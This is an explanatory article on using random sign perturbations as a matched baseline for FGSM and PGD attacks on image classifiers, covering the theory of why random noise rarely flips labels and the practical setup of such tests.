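# Random sign perturbations as a baseline for adversarial robustness tests

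## What is a random sign perturbation, and why test one beside an attack?

A random sign perturbation changes every value in a model's input by the same fixed amount, with a fair coin flip deciding whether each value goes up or down. Researchers use it as a baseline when they test adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. They compare the model's accuracy under an attack with its accuracy under random sign perturbations of the same size.

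Most of this testing is done on image classifiers. A classifier takes an input x, which for a greyscale image is a list of d pixel values, scores each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest score. Images in MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in much of the early work, are 28 by 28 pixels, so d is 784. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that measures how badly a classifier with parameters θ does on x when the correct label is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is near zero when the model gives the correct label a probability close to one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

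Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps θ fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input x instead. This gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel. If the entry is positive, brightening the pixel slightly would raise the loss; if it is negative, darkening the pixel slightly would. The size of the entry is how fast the loss changes as the pixel changes.

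### Attacks with a size limit

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. Two common measures of its size are the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single input value, and the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Most of the attacks in this literature limit the L-infinity norm to a maximum called epsilon (ε). *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives a practical reason for using this norm, which is that it permits the widest range of perturbations for the same ε.

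Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had a different reason. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good grounds for responding to changes below that. They then introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function turns each nonzero entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so the corresponding pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. An entry that is exactly zero stays zero and its pixel doesn't move, but this is rare in deep networks. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other perturbation within the limit could raise it more. Real networks are nonlinear, so FGSM can miss the worst case. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes this drawback, but also that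 FGSM needs only one forward and one backward pass per image. It adds that the attacker must also keep the altered pixels inside the valid range from 0 to 1.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is a step size, usually smaller than ε, and Π is the projection. After each step, Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The attack recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can account for curvature in the loss that a single step ignores. Mądry and colleagues ran it from many random starting points inside the ε limit.

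### The same step without the gradient

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, wrote down the random version:

x′ = x + ε · sign(N)

N is standard normal noise, drawn independently for each pixel from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. The curve is symmetric about zero, so each draw is equally likely to be positive or negative, and sign(N) is equivalent to d fair coin flips. Statisticians call these random signs Rademacher noise. The formula is the same as FGSM's, except that noise replaces the gradient.

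An image of four pixels is enough to see the difference. Take ε = 0.1 and suppose the gradient has the entries below.

| Pixel | Original value | Gradient | FGSM sign | After FGSM | Coin flip | After random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | + | 0.60 | + | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.3 | − | 0.10 | + | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.1 | + | 0.90 | − | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −0.6 | − | 0.30 | + | 0.50 |

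Both perturbations have an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.2, the square root of four times 0.01. They differ only in their signs, which match on the first pixel alone. We can estimate how each perturbation changes the loss by multiplying each pixel's change by its gradient entry and adding the results. By this estimate, FGSM raises the loss by about 0.18, while this random draw of signs lowers it by about 0.02.

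Another random draw would give a different result, and in this four-pixel example one draw in sixteen, on average, would match the FGSM pattern exactly. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the chance of an exact match is one in 2⁷⁸⁴, and with so many pixels the changes that raise the loss and those that lower it mostly cancel.

The match in size holds for images of any dimension. *Make Some Noise* (2022), a paper on adversarial training, gives the squared L2 norm of an FGSM perturbation as dε², where d is the number of entries. A random sign perturbation has the same squared norm because each of its entries also contributes ε². MNIST images have 28 × 28 pixels, so at ε = 0.25, a value Goodfellow and colleagues used, both perturbations have an L2 norm of 0.25 × 28, or 7.

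### Size or direction?

*Evasion Attacks* (2026) provides an example of attack results without a random sign control. Its MNIST classifier labeled 98.63% of clean test images correctly. FGSM reduced that accuracy to 84.62% at ε = 0.10. PGD with 20 steps reduced it to 75.14% at the same ε and to 0.41% at ε = 0.30. The paper argues that, because clean accuracy was high, the drop was caused by the perturbations rather than by a weak classifier.

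Shifting every pixel by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a large change, and it might make a classifier misread a digit however the shifts were chosen. Clean accuracy can't rule this out, because clean images are unchanged. The drop in accuracy could come from the perturbation's size, its direction, or both.

At ε = 0.10, PGD lowered the classifier's accuracy by about nine and a half points more than FGSM did. FGSM already moves essentially every pixel to the limit, so PGD's perturbation cannot be meaningfully larger, and the extra drop must come from a better choice of direction. But both attacks use the gradient, so comparing them doesn't show what the accuracy would be under a perturbation chosen without it.

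Testing a random sign perturbation at the same ε provides that missing number. The perturbation is a matched control, meaning that it shares stated properties of the attack, here its size in both norms, but not its direction. If accuracy at ε = 0.30 stayed near 98% under random signs, size alone could not explain a fall to 0.41% under the attack. If accuracy also collapsed under random signs, most of the damage would occur without an adversary. The gap is accuracy under the random control minus accuracy under the attack at the same ε.

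Random signs and FGSM can also serve as the two ends of a scale that measures how much of the gradient goes into the signs. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) extended an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in which FGSM has the correct sign for only some of the pixels. They used 1,000 random images from each of three datasets: MNIST, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and the larger photographs of ImageNet. Correct signs on the 30% of input values with the largest gradient entries were enough for a misclassification rate of about 70% on all three. The limit on the size of the change stayed the same throughout, so a modest share of the gradient caused most of the misclassifications.

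### Where the comparison came from

Researchers have compared attacks with noise since the term "adversarial example" was introduced. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images that a network got wrong after almost imperceptible changes. Before FGSM existed, they used a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest L2 change that would alter a network's answer, and they reported its size as the root-mean-square change per pixel. This measure is easy to compare across perturbations because Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a root-mean-square change of about 0.1, and a random sign perturbation has one of exactly ε.

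Their table of MNIST results ends with two rows of Gaussian noise, included for reference. Two small networks with sigmoid units misclassified every image after adversarial changes averaging 0.058 and 0.065. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than 50% larger than either change, caused no errors in either network. Noise of 0.3 caused error rates of 5% and 4.3%. The researchers also tried a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of pixel values. Accuracy was still 51%, though the digits were hardly readable.

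The 100% failure rate was guaranteed, since the optimiser's task was to find a change that worked; the finding is how small the changes were. The 0% comes from training images, which both networks already classified perfectly. A second experiment in the same paper is a fairer comparison because it uses test images, and its noise and adversarial changes are nearly equal in size. Noise of 0.06 raised the error rates of three networks by at most half a percentage point, from between 2.0% and 2.1% on clean test images to between 2.2% and 2.6%. Adversarial changes of 0.058 to 0.062 made each network fail on every image designed against it.

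Gaussian noise is harder to match to FGSM in size. If its standard deviation equals ε, its L2 norm is about the same as FGSM's, but roughly a third of the pixels change by more than ε, which is FGSM's limit. Cutting the noise down to fit that limit makes its L2 norm too small. Kurakin and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε/2, truncated at −ε and +ε. Its root-mean-square change per pixel is about 0.44ε, less than half of FGSM's. Random signs match FGSM in both the L2 norm and the maximum change per pixel. Kurakin and colleagues do not give this arithmetic, and explain the sign version only as an attempt at a random perturbation with "similar structure to perturbations generated by FGSM".

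Kurakin and colleagues (2016) list the random sign perturbation in an appendix as a way to alter training images for an ImageNet classifier, not as a test. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on random ±ε changes as a control two years earlier. A better source for the test-time argument is Goodfellow's lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016). One slide shows three perturbations, each with an L2 norm of 3.96. The first changes the true class of the image, the second is random and leaves the class unchanged, and the third turns the image into something that belongs to no class. Goodfellow notes on the slide that 3.96 is small and that 7 is more typical, which is the norm that ε = 0.25 gives on MNIST. Perturbations of equal length can therefore have very different effects, even on the true content of the image. A later slide is captioned "Adversarial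 examples are not noise".

Researchers still test random perturbations beside attacks. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (2025) plots equal-sized random noise beside L-infinity attacks, labels it the negative control, and finds that it has minimal effect. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) used random and adversarial steps for a different purpose, to test how nearly linear a network is around a data point. A linear approximation predicted the network's output well along both kinds of step.

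Some attacks also use sign(N), as a first step rather than as a control. *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes a variant of FGSM, due to Tramèr and colleagues, that takes a random sign step of size ε/2 before following the gradient. The loss can be jagged very close to a data point, which makes the gradient there unreliable, so the random step moves the input away before the attacker computes the gradient.

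## Why does a random sign perturbation usually do so little?

In an image with many pixels, the effects of random sign changes mostly cancel, while those of FGSM's changes add up. For a linear classifier, we can calculate how large the difference is.

### The linear case

A linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The correct class's score minus another class's score has the same form, w·x + b, where x is the image and w and b are the differences between the two classes' weights and constants. The correct class scores higher as long as this difference is positive. A perturbation δ changes the difference by w·δ, the sum of each pixel's weight in w times that pixel's change.

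FGSM picks the sign of each change to push the score difference down, so δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ). Every product wᵢδᵢ is then −ε|wᵢ|. No term cancels any other, and the total drop is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

Under random signs, each product is +ε|wᵢ| or −ε|wᵢ| with equal probability. The average change is therefore zero. The coin flips are independent, so their variances add: each pixel contributes ε²wᵢ², the total variance is ε²‖w‖₂², and the standard deviation is ε‖w‖₂. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded random variables, limits how often the coin flips do much better than this:

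P(drop of at least t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2ε²‖w‖₂²))

The ratio of FGSM's shift to the standard deviation of the random shift is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. It ranges from 1, when a single pixel has all the weight, to √d, when all the weights have the same absolute size. For weights drawn from a bell curve, the ratio is near the top of that range. Their average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times their standard deviation, so the ratio is about √(2d/π). That is 22 for MNIST (d = 784), 44 for CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) and 310 for colour images 224 pixels on a side (d = 150,528).

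For the CIFAR-10 ratio, Hoeffding's inequality implies that a random sign perturbation has at most a 6 in 100,000 chance of achieving at least a tenth of FGSM's drop, and less than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁶ chance of achieving at least half of it.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a closely related result in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*. For a linear classifier, they compared the smallest adversarial change with the noise needed to change the classifier's answer in some small, fixed fraction of draws. Measured by L-infinity limit, the noise must be larger by a factor of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. Their noise is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε instead of taking only the two end values, which lowers the standard deviation of the shift by a factor of √3 but doesn't change how it depends on w.

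### When the ratio is small

Sparse weights are the exception, because if only k input values matter, and matter equally, the ratio is √k however large the image is. A classifier that used 31 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values would have a ratio of 5.6. If it used only one, a random sign perturbation would match FGSM exactly in half of all draws. The gradient in the four-pixel example has a ratio of 1.7.

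Researchers use this ratio under other names. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, divide it by √d, which gives the cosine of the angle between a gradient and the vector of its signs. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) squares it and calls the result the participation ratio. The squared ratio equals k when k pixels share the weight equally, so it works as an effective count of the pixels that the model is sensitive to.

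In a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of w. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained many convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using several defences at several strengths. They found an almost perfectly linear relation between the loss gradient's average L1 and L2 norms, with the same slope for every training method. They would expect this if the gradient's entries behaved like uncorrelated variables of equal variance. The result suggests that these networks' gradients spread over many pixels, as Gaussian weights do, and that the defences did not make them sparse.

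### A worked example with a flat boundary

This example uses a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. It assumes that the decision boundary, where the two classes tie, is flat and that its weights look Gaussian. The image's L2 distance from the boundary is its score difference divided by ‖w‖₂, so dividing the two shifts by ‖w‖₂ turns them into distances too. FGSM moves the image 44.2 × 8/255 ≈ 1.39 towards the boundary, so it flips the label of any image closer than that. Random signs move the image towards or away from the boundary by an amount with standard deviation ε.

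Both perturbations have an L2 norm of ε√d, which is 1.74 here. FGSM moves the input 80% of that distance towards the boundary, while a typical random draw moves it about 2%. The rest of the random perturbation runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the label.

| L2 distance to the boundary | Does FGSM flip the label? | Chance that one random draw does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Yes | 37.5% |
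| 0.03 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.05 | Yes | 5.5% |
| 0.10 | Yes | 0.07% |
| 0.50 | Yes | Practically zero |
| 1.50 | No | Practically zero |

These chances come from the normal curve, which closely approximates a sum of thousands of small independent terms. Hoeffding's inequality needs no approximation but gives a looser upper bound of 0.6% at a distance of 0.1.

So random signs can realistically flip only images within about 0.1 of the boundary, while FGSM reaches almost 14 times as far. For random signs to flip an image at distance 1.39 in even 1% of draws, ε would have to be about 0.6, more than half of the brightness range. No value of ε can raise the flip rate across one flat boundary above 50%, because half of all draws move the image away from the boundary.

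### Do real networks behave this way?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran the calculation in reverse. Suppose a classifier with a flat boundary misreads a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The distance from the clean image to its nearest error must then be

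−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.23. The dimension d does not appear in this formula, but it does determine how far away the noisy copies are. In three dimensions they are typically 0.17 from the clean image; in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions they are 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. The formula also works for random signs, with ε in place of σ, as long as the weights are spread over many pixels.

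They then tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors in 1% of draws and used PGD to search for the closest error. For most images, the distance PGD found was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. The prediction was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose boundary was further away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, noise with a typical length of 31.4 made the network answer "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when they let PGD search for any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, on the boundary with a different class. An estimate based on one type of error under noise can therefore be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any type.

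Franceschi and colleagues reached a similar result by predicting noise tolerance from adversarial attacks. They fitted one constant on a linear MNIST classifier, then reused it to predict how much noise VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network, could tolerate. The predictions were accurate on 200 images for every noise shape they tried, including noise limited in the L-infinity norm. Their theory also implies that networks should tolerate coarse rounding of pixel values, because rounding errors act much like random noise. Most of the ImageNet images they tested kept their label at 3 bits per value, or eight brightness levels, even though the rounding visibly degraded them.

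### Curved boundaries

Neural networks are not linear, so a proof for them has to account for curved decision boundaries. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that linear classifiers with d-dimensional inputs tolerate random noise whose L2 norm is about √d times that of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to curved boundaries and to perturbations that are only partly random.

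They defined two settings. In the random regime, the image moves along a uniformly random direction, forwards or backwards, until the label changes. In the semi-random regime, an attacker finds the shortest perturbation within a random subspace of dimension m that changes the label. The random regime is the case m = 1, and at m = d the attacker can use the whole input space.

For linear classifiers, their theorem puts the length of the semi-random perturbation at about

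√(d/m) · ‖r\*‖₂

where r\* is the shortest perturbation of any kind that changes the label. The reason is geometric. The part of the weight vector that lies inside a random m-dimensional subspace has about √(m/d) of its full length, so the attacker must go √(d/m) times as far to get the same effect. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the best one. On ImageNet that can still be hard to see, whereas the factor for a single random direction is nearly 400. A little freedom to choose the direction goes a long way, as it did when Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly gave FGSM only some of the correct signs.

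The theorem is much looser for one random direction than for many. At m = 250 or more, the squared length is within about 20% to 30% of the estimate. At m = 1, the theorem's constants allow a length from 0.31√d to 33√d times ‖r\*‖₂, and this range is guaranteed with a probability of 90% for one pair of classes. Much of this width is unavoidable, because a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary and cross it only very far away. For the flat boundary at distance 0.1 in the worked example, a perturbation along half of all random directions would have to be longer than 8.2 to cross, while the length available at ε = 8/255 is 1.74.

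For a nonlinear classifier, the estimate holds if the boundary doesn't bend too sharply. Fawzi and colleagues measured bending by fitting balls against the boundary from both sides. The curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits at the tightest spot. Their condition for each nearby rival class k is

κ · ‖rᵏ‖₂ ≤ (0.2 / ζ₂) · (m/d)

where rᵏ is the shortest perturbation that reaches class k and ζ₂ is a constant no smaller than 1 that depends on m and the chosen probability. The condition concerns one pair of classes at a time, so the sharp corners where three classes meet don't violate it.

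With m = 1, the condition for CIFAR-10 requires a radius at least 15,000 times the distance to the boundary, even if ζ₂ is only 1. Fawzi and colleagues didn't show that any network meets this condition. They drew two-dimensional slices of the boundaries of three classifiers and, for one of them, estimated the curvature of the lines in the slice. The estimate was low enough for m equal to a thousandth of d, but they acknowledged that curvature in a slice is not the κ of the theorem.

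They tested the conclusion directly in their main experiment. For each of 1,000 images per network, they divided the length of the semi-random perturbation by the length of the shortest one, then multiplied by √(m/d), so the result would be 1 if the prediction were exact. They did this for a small network, LeNet, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10, with the highest for LeNet on CIFAR-10 at m = d/100.

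The agreement is impressive, but the smallest subspaces they tested had d/100 dimensions, or about 8 for MNIST, 31 for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for ImageNet, and an attacker still chose the best direction within each. The table has no entry for m = 1, the case closest to a random sign perturbation, and its entries for m = d equal 1 by definition. The noise experiments by Ford and colleagues and by Franceschi and colleagues are better evidence for single random directions.

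Later measurements help explain why treating the boundary as flat works so well. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) estimated the boundary's curvature in every direction near 1,000 images and found it close to zero in the large majority of directions and substantial in a few. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) similarly describes the boundary as close in a few directions and further away in most. But the curvature estimates depend on the scale of the measurement. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so its exact curvature is everywhere either zero or undefined.

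### From random directions to random signs

Fawzi and colleagues' random directions can point anywhere in the input space, while random sign perturbations point only to the corners of a cube. This restriction makes little difference for a boundary that depends on many pixels. Under both kinds of perturbation, the movement towards a flat boundary has mean zero, and its variance is the same if the perturbations have the same length. Its distribution is also close to normal in both cases, provided that no handful of pixels dominates the weights.

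The same holds for larger subspaces. Fawzi and colleagues' proof relies on a lemma from work on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss theorem, which concerns how well random projections preserve lengths. *Simple, unified analysis of Johnson-Lindenstrauss with applications* (2024) derives the same guarantee for projections built from coin flips as for those built from uniformly random directions. *On Sparsity and Sub-Gaussianity in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Garivier and Pilliat, 2024) shows that the random entries must have a variance of 1 and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Coin flips of ±1 meet both conditions.

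Random signs and random directions no longer match when the weights are sparse. Suppose the boundary depends on a single pixel and ε is again 0.031. If the boundary is 0.02 away, random signs cross it in half of all draws, while random directions of the same length cross it in about 26%. If it is 0.04 away, random signs never cross it, because they move each pixel by only 0.031, but random directions still cross it in about 10% of draws.

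Curvature could also affect the results at large ε, because it adds a term to the score change that grows with ε² and need not average out to zero. This term has the same average for random signs and random directions of the same length, so switching between them wouldn't reveal the problem. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* found that images share many of the directions in which the boundary curves. If curvature did shift the scores under random perturbations, it could therefore shift them in the same direction across much of a test set.

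### How much does dimension explain?

These calculations all take the distance to the boundary as given. They explain why a random perturbation falls short of a boundary that an attack can reach, but not why the boundary is so close to ordinary images. Researchers disagree about whether high dimension explains that closeness.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the effect of FGSM grows with the number of inputs. If a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have average size m, FGSM shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the rate of growth. Standard initialisation scales the weights by 1/√n, so the shift grows like √n. With this scaling ‖w‖₂ stays about constant, so the typical shift from a random sign perturbation, ε‖w‖₂, doesn't grow. On this account, adversarial vulnerability comes from the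 classifiers.

Others have blamed concentration of measure, a geometric property of many high-dimensional spaces. In these spaces, almost every point is close to any set that fills a reasonable share of the volume, and the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong might be such a set. Ford and colleagues give a version that holds for any classifier. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around an image causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary puts errors as far from the noisy copies as this bound allows. The bound doesn't guarantee that the clean image is equally close to an error.

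Theorems about the clean images need assumptions about how the images are distributed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, presents one such theorem for data on a high-dimensional sphere and concludes that the theorem probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that researchers should look at the dimension of the model's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the model assigns to a class, instead of the dimension of the input space or the data.

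Experiments on image size help separate these explanations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels on a side by copying pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. A classifier could cancel the enlargement by averaging each b × b block of copies. FGSM's shift would stay the same, while the random shift would shrink by a factor of b because the random signs within a block would average out. The gap between attack and control could therefore widen without the attack getting stronger. The networks they trained did not learn this averaging on their own. The L1 norm of their gradients grew in proportion to √d, and the attack succeeded more often at larger sizes, though clean accuracy stayed the same. Strong adversarial training removed most of the dependence on size.

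In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side, so the larger versions kept more real detail. They trained 192 networks on three datasets, each network at one size, and measured the mean squared change per input value that an L2 version of PGD needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this change was about 6 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 on food photographs, and more than 20 times smaller on ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which image generator made a picture.

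A mean squared change hides the growth in the number of values, so it is useful to convert it to an L2 distance by multiplying by that number and taking the square root. The results for an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the food photographs are:

| Pixels per side | Input values | Root-mean-square change per value, in brightness levels of 1/255 | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
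| 64 | 12,288 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

The change per value fell by almost two thirds, but the L2 distance more than doubled. For a flat boundary and a fixed ε, the chance that random signs flip an image's label depends only on the L2 distance. Random signs should therefore flip this network's labels even less often at 400 pixels than at 64, although the attack needs a smaller change to each pixel. For the same architecture on ResynthDB, the L2 distance instead shrank from 0.29 to 0.16. Even at 0.16, under the flat-boundary formula, a random draw with ε = 8/255 has only about a one in five million chance of flipping the label.

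Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked whether their images meet the assumptions of the concentration theorems, and the images don't seem to. The volume that each class occupies shrank at least exponentially as the dimension grew, and with the researchers' estimates, one theorem's lower bound on the chance of an adversarial example fell below zero. Attacks still became easier as the images got larger. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the interplay of geometry and data or the architecture of the networks.

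## How is the baseline set up and reported?

The code for the comparison is short, but a few ordinary choices in it can make the attack and random sign perturbations differ in size without raising an error.

### The procedure

1. Choose a fixed list of test images that the model classifies correctly, and use it for every condition.
2. Set ε in pixel units, such as 8/255 of the brightness range, before any normalisation.
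3. Switch the model to evaluation mode.
4. Flip a coin for every colour channel of every pixel, with fresh flips for each image.
5. Add +ε or −ε to each value according to its coin.
6. Clip the result to the valid range, usually 0 to 1.
7. Round to 8 bits if the attack does.
8. Normalise and classify the image, then save the model's scores and the change that remains after clipping and rounding.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 8 with K different random seeds.
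10. Run the attack on the same images at the same ε, and repeat everything over a range of ε that includes zero.

```
model.eval()
for eps in [0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255]:
    for x, y in images:                         # values in [0, 1]
        a = finish(attack(scores, x, y, eps))
        save("attack", eps, scores(a), a - x)
        for seed in 1..K:
            s = coin_flips(x.shape, x.id, seed) # +1 or -1 per pixel and channel
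            r = finish(x + eps * s)
            save("random", eps, seed, scores(r), r - x)

finish(z) = round_to_8_bits(clip(z, 0, 1))      # drop the rounding if the attack has none
scores(z) = model(normalise(z))
```

The coin flips depend on the image and the seed but not on ε, so each draw keeps the same signs as ε grows. This removes some of the random variation between points on the curve. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) shares random seeds between conditions for the same reason. It studies attacks that limit a perturbation's L1 norm, but many of its controls also apply to random signs.

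They also score each model only on images that it classified correctly before the attack. For one CIFAR-10 network, that was 9,497 of the 10,000 test images. Accuracy at ε = 0 is then 100%, and every error under either perturbation is new. On the full test set, random signs would also correct a few of the model's original errors, which would offset some of the new ones. A comparison of two models should use only images that both classify correctly.

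### Why test a range of ε?

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that robustness evaluations should rest on the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size (ε), not on a single ε. Testing at only one ε can hide a weakness in the attack. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network with one step towards the class that it rated least likely. Accuracy was 30.8% at ε = 2/255, 27.2% at both 4/255 and 8/255, and 29.5% at 16/255. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise with ε, because a larger ε permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the rise at 16/255 must come from a weakness of the one-step attack. Accuracy under random signs can rise without a fault in the test, because a draw at 16/255 tests only changes of exactly that size.

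FGSM can also be misleading on networks trained against it. One such network in the same study classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues believe that the network had learned to recognise the simple pattern that FGSM adds, which depends on the true label. The effect vanished with iterative attacks, so reporting PGD, which is also iterative, alongside FGSM is safer.

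The attack should also stay within every limit while it searches. Shirian and colleagues ran two L1 attacks without a cap on the change to each pixel, then cut off the largest changes. The attacks succeeded on 46.7% and 3.8% of images. When they enforced the same cap at every step, both attacks succeeded on about 92%. Imposing a limit only at the end can weaken the attack and make the gap between it and the random baseline look smaller than it is.

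### Clipping

The black background pixels in MNIST digits have the value 0, so clipping cancels a change of −ε there but leaves +ε as it is. If 80% of an image's 784 pixels are black and the rest can change by ε in either direction, about 470 pixels change on average, and the L2 norm of the perturbation is about 21.7ε instead of the 28ε it would be without clipping.

The image also gets brighter. The average change on the black pixels is +ε/2, so at ε = 0.25 the whole image brightens by 0.1 on average, which is large compared with MNIST's average brightness of about 0.13. Every draw contains this shift, so it does not cancel as the random signs do. For a linear classifier, this shift changes the score difference by ε/2 times the sum of the weights on the black pixels, which need not be zero.

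Sending every black pixel upwards would restore the perturbation's full size, but it would also turn the background a uniform grey, with no randomness. Keeping the clipping and reporting the average change along with the norms is better. Clipped random signs also have the same form as the successful L-infinity attacks that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) observed in *Square Attack*. Those attacks usually move a value up or down by ε, or to the end of the brightness range if that comes first.

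Clipping also shrinks FGSM perturbations. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) measured perturbations after clipping on 1,000 MNIST images. At ε = 8/255, FGSM's average L2 norm was 0.67 and its average L1 norm was 14.3. If all 784 pixels had moved by ε, the norms would have been 0.88 and 24.6. An L1 norm of 14.3 is equivalent to about 455 pixels moving by ε, close to the 470 in the example above. Clipping may therefore shrink random sign and FGSM perturbations by about the same amount on MNIST, but this isn't guaranteed, because FGSM's signs on the background depend on the model.

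### Zero gradients

Random signs also change pixels whose gradient is exactly zero, which FGSM leaves unchanged. A pixel's gradient can be zero when preprocessing crops the pixel out, or when all the units that take the pixel as input are inactive. If 10% of the gradient entries are zero, the L2 norm of the FGSM perturbation is about 5% smaller than that of the random sign perturbation.

When a model's prediction is very confident, the cross-entropy gradient can become so small that low-precision arithmetic rounds all of it to zero. FGSM then returns the clean image, and the test records a success for the model. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the margin as the loss in their own attack, and the margin's gradient does not shrink as confidence grows.

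When only some gradient entries are zero, the random version can match FGSM by changing only the pixels that FGSM changes. This gives the control a little information from the gradient, namely which entries are nonzero, but not their signs. Reporting the share of zero entries lets readers judge whether the correction matters.

### Signs, normalisation and rounding

Each colour channel of a pixel needs its own random sign. If all three channels share one sign, the noise is grey, and its effect on a linear classifier depends on how the three weights combine. The typical shift in the score difference is √3 times as large as with separate signs if the weights are equal, and zero if they sum to zero. Another easy mistake is to add the same pattern to every image in a batch. The images' errors then tend to occur together, and accuracy varies more between seeds.

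Most image models normalise their input by subtracting an average from each channel and dividing by a standard deviation. For colour photographs, that standard deviation is often about 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. Adding a perturbation of 8/255 after normalisation would therefore be a mistake, because it would change the original pixel by only about 2/255, a quarter of the intended amount. Clipping normalised values to between 0 and 1 would also destroy much of the image, because about half of those values are negative.

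*CCAR* (2026) shows why papers need to state the units. It adds Gaussian noise to normalised test images but gives its FGSM limits as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, so a reader cannot compare the size of the noise with that of the FGSM perturbations without knowing the normalisation constants. Shirian and colleagues avoid the problem by putting normalisation inside the classifier and measuring every change on the 0-to-1 scale.

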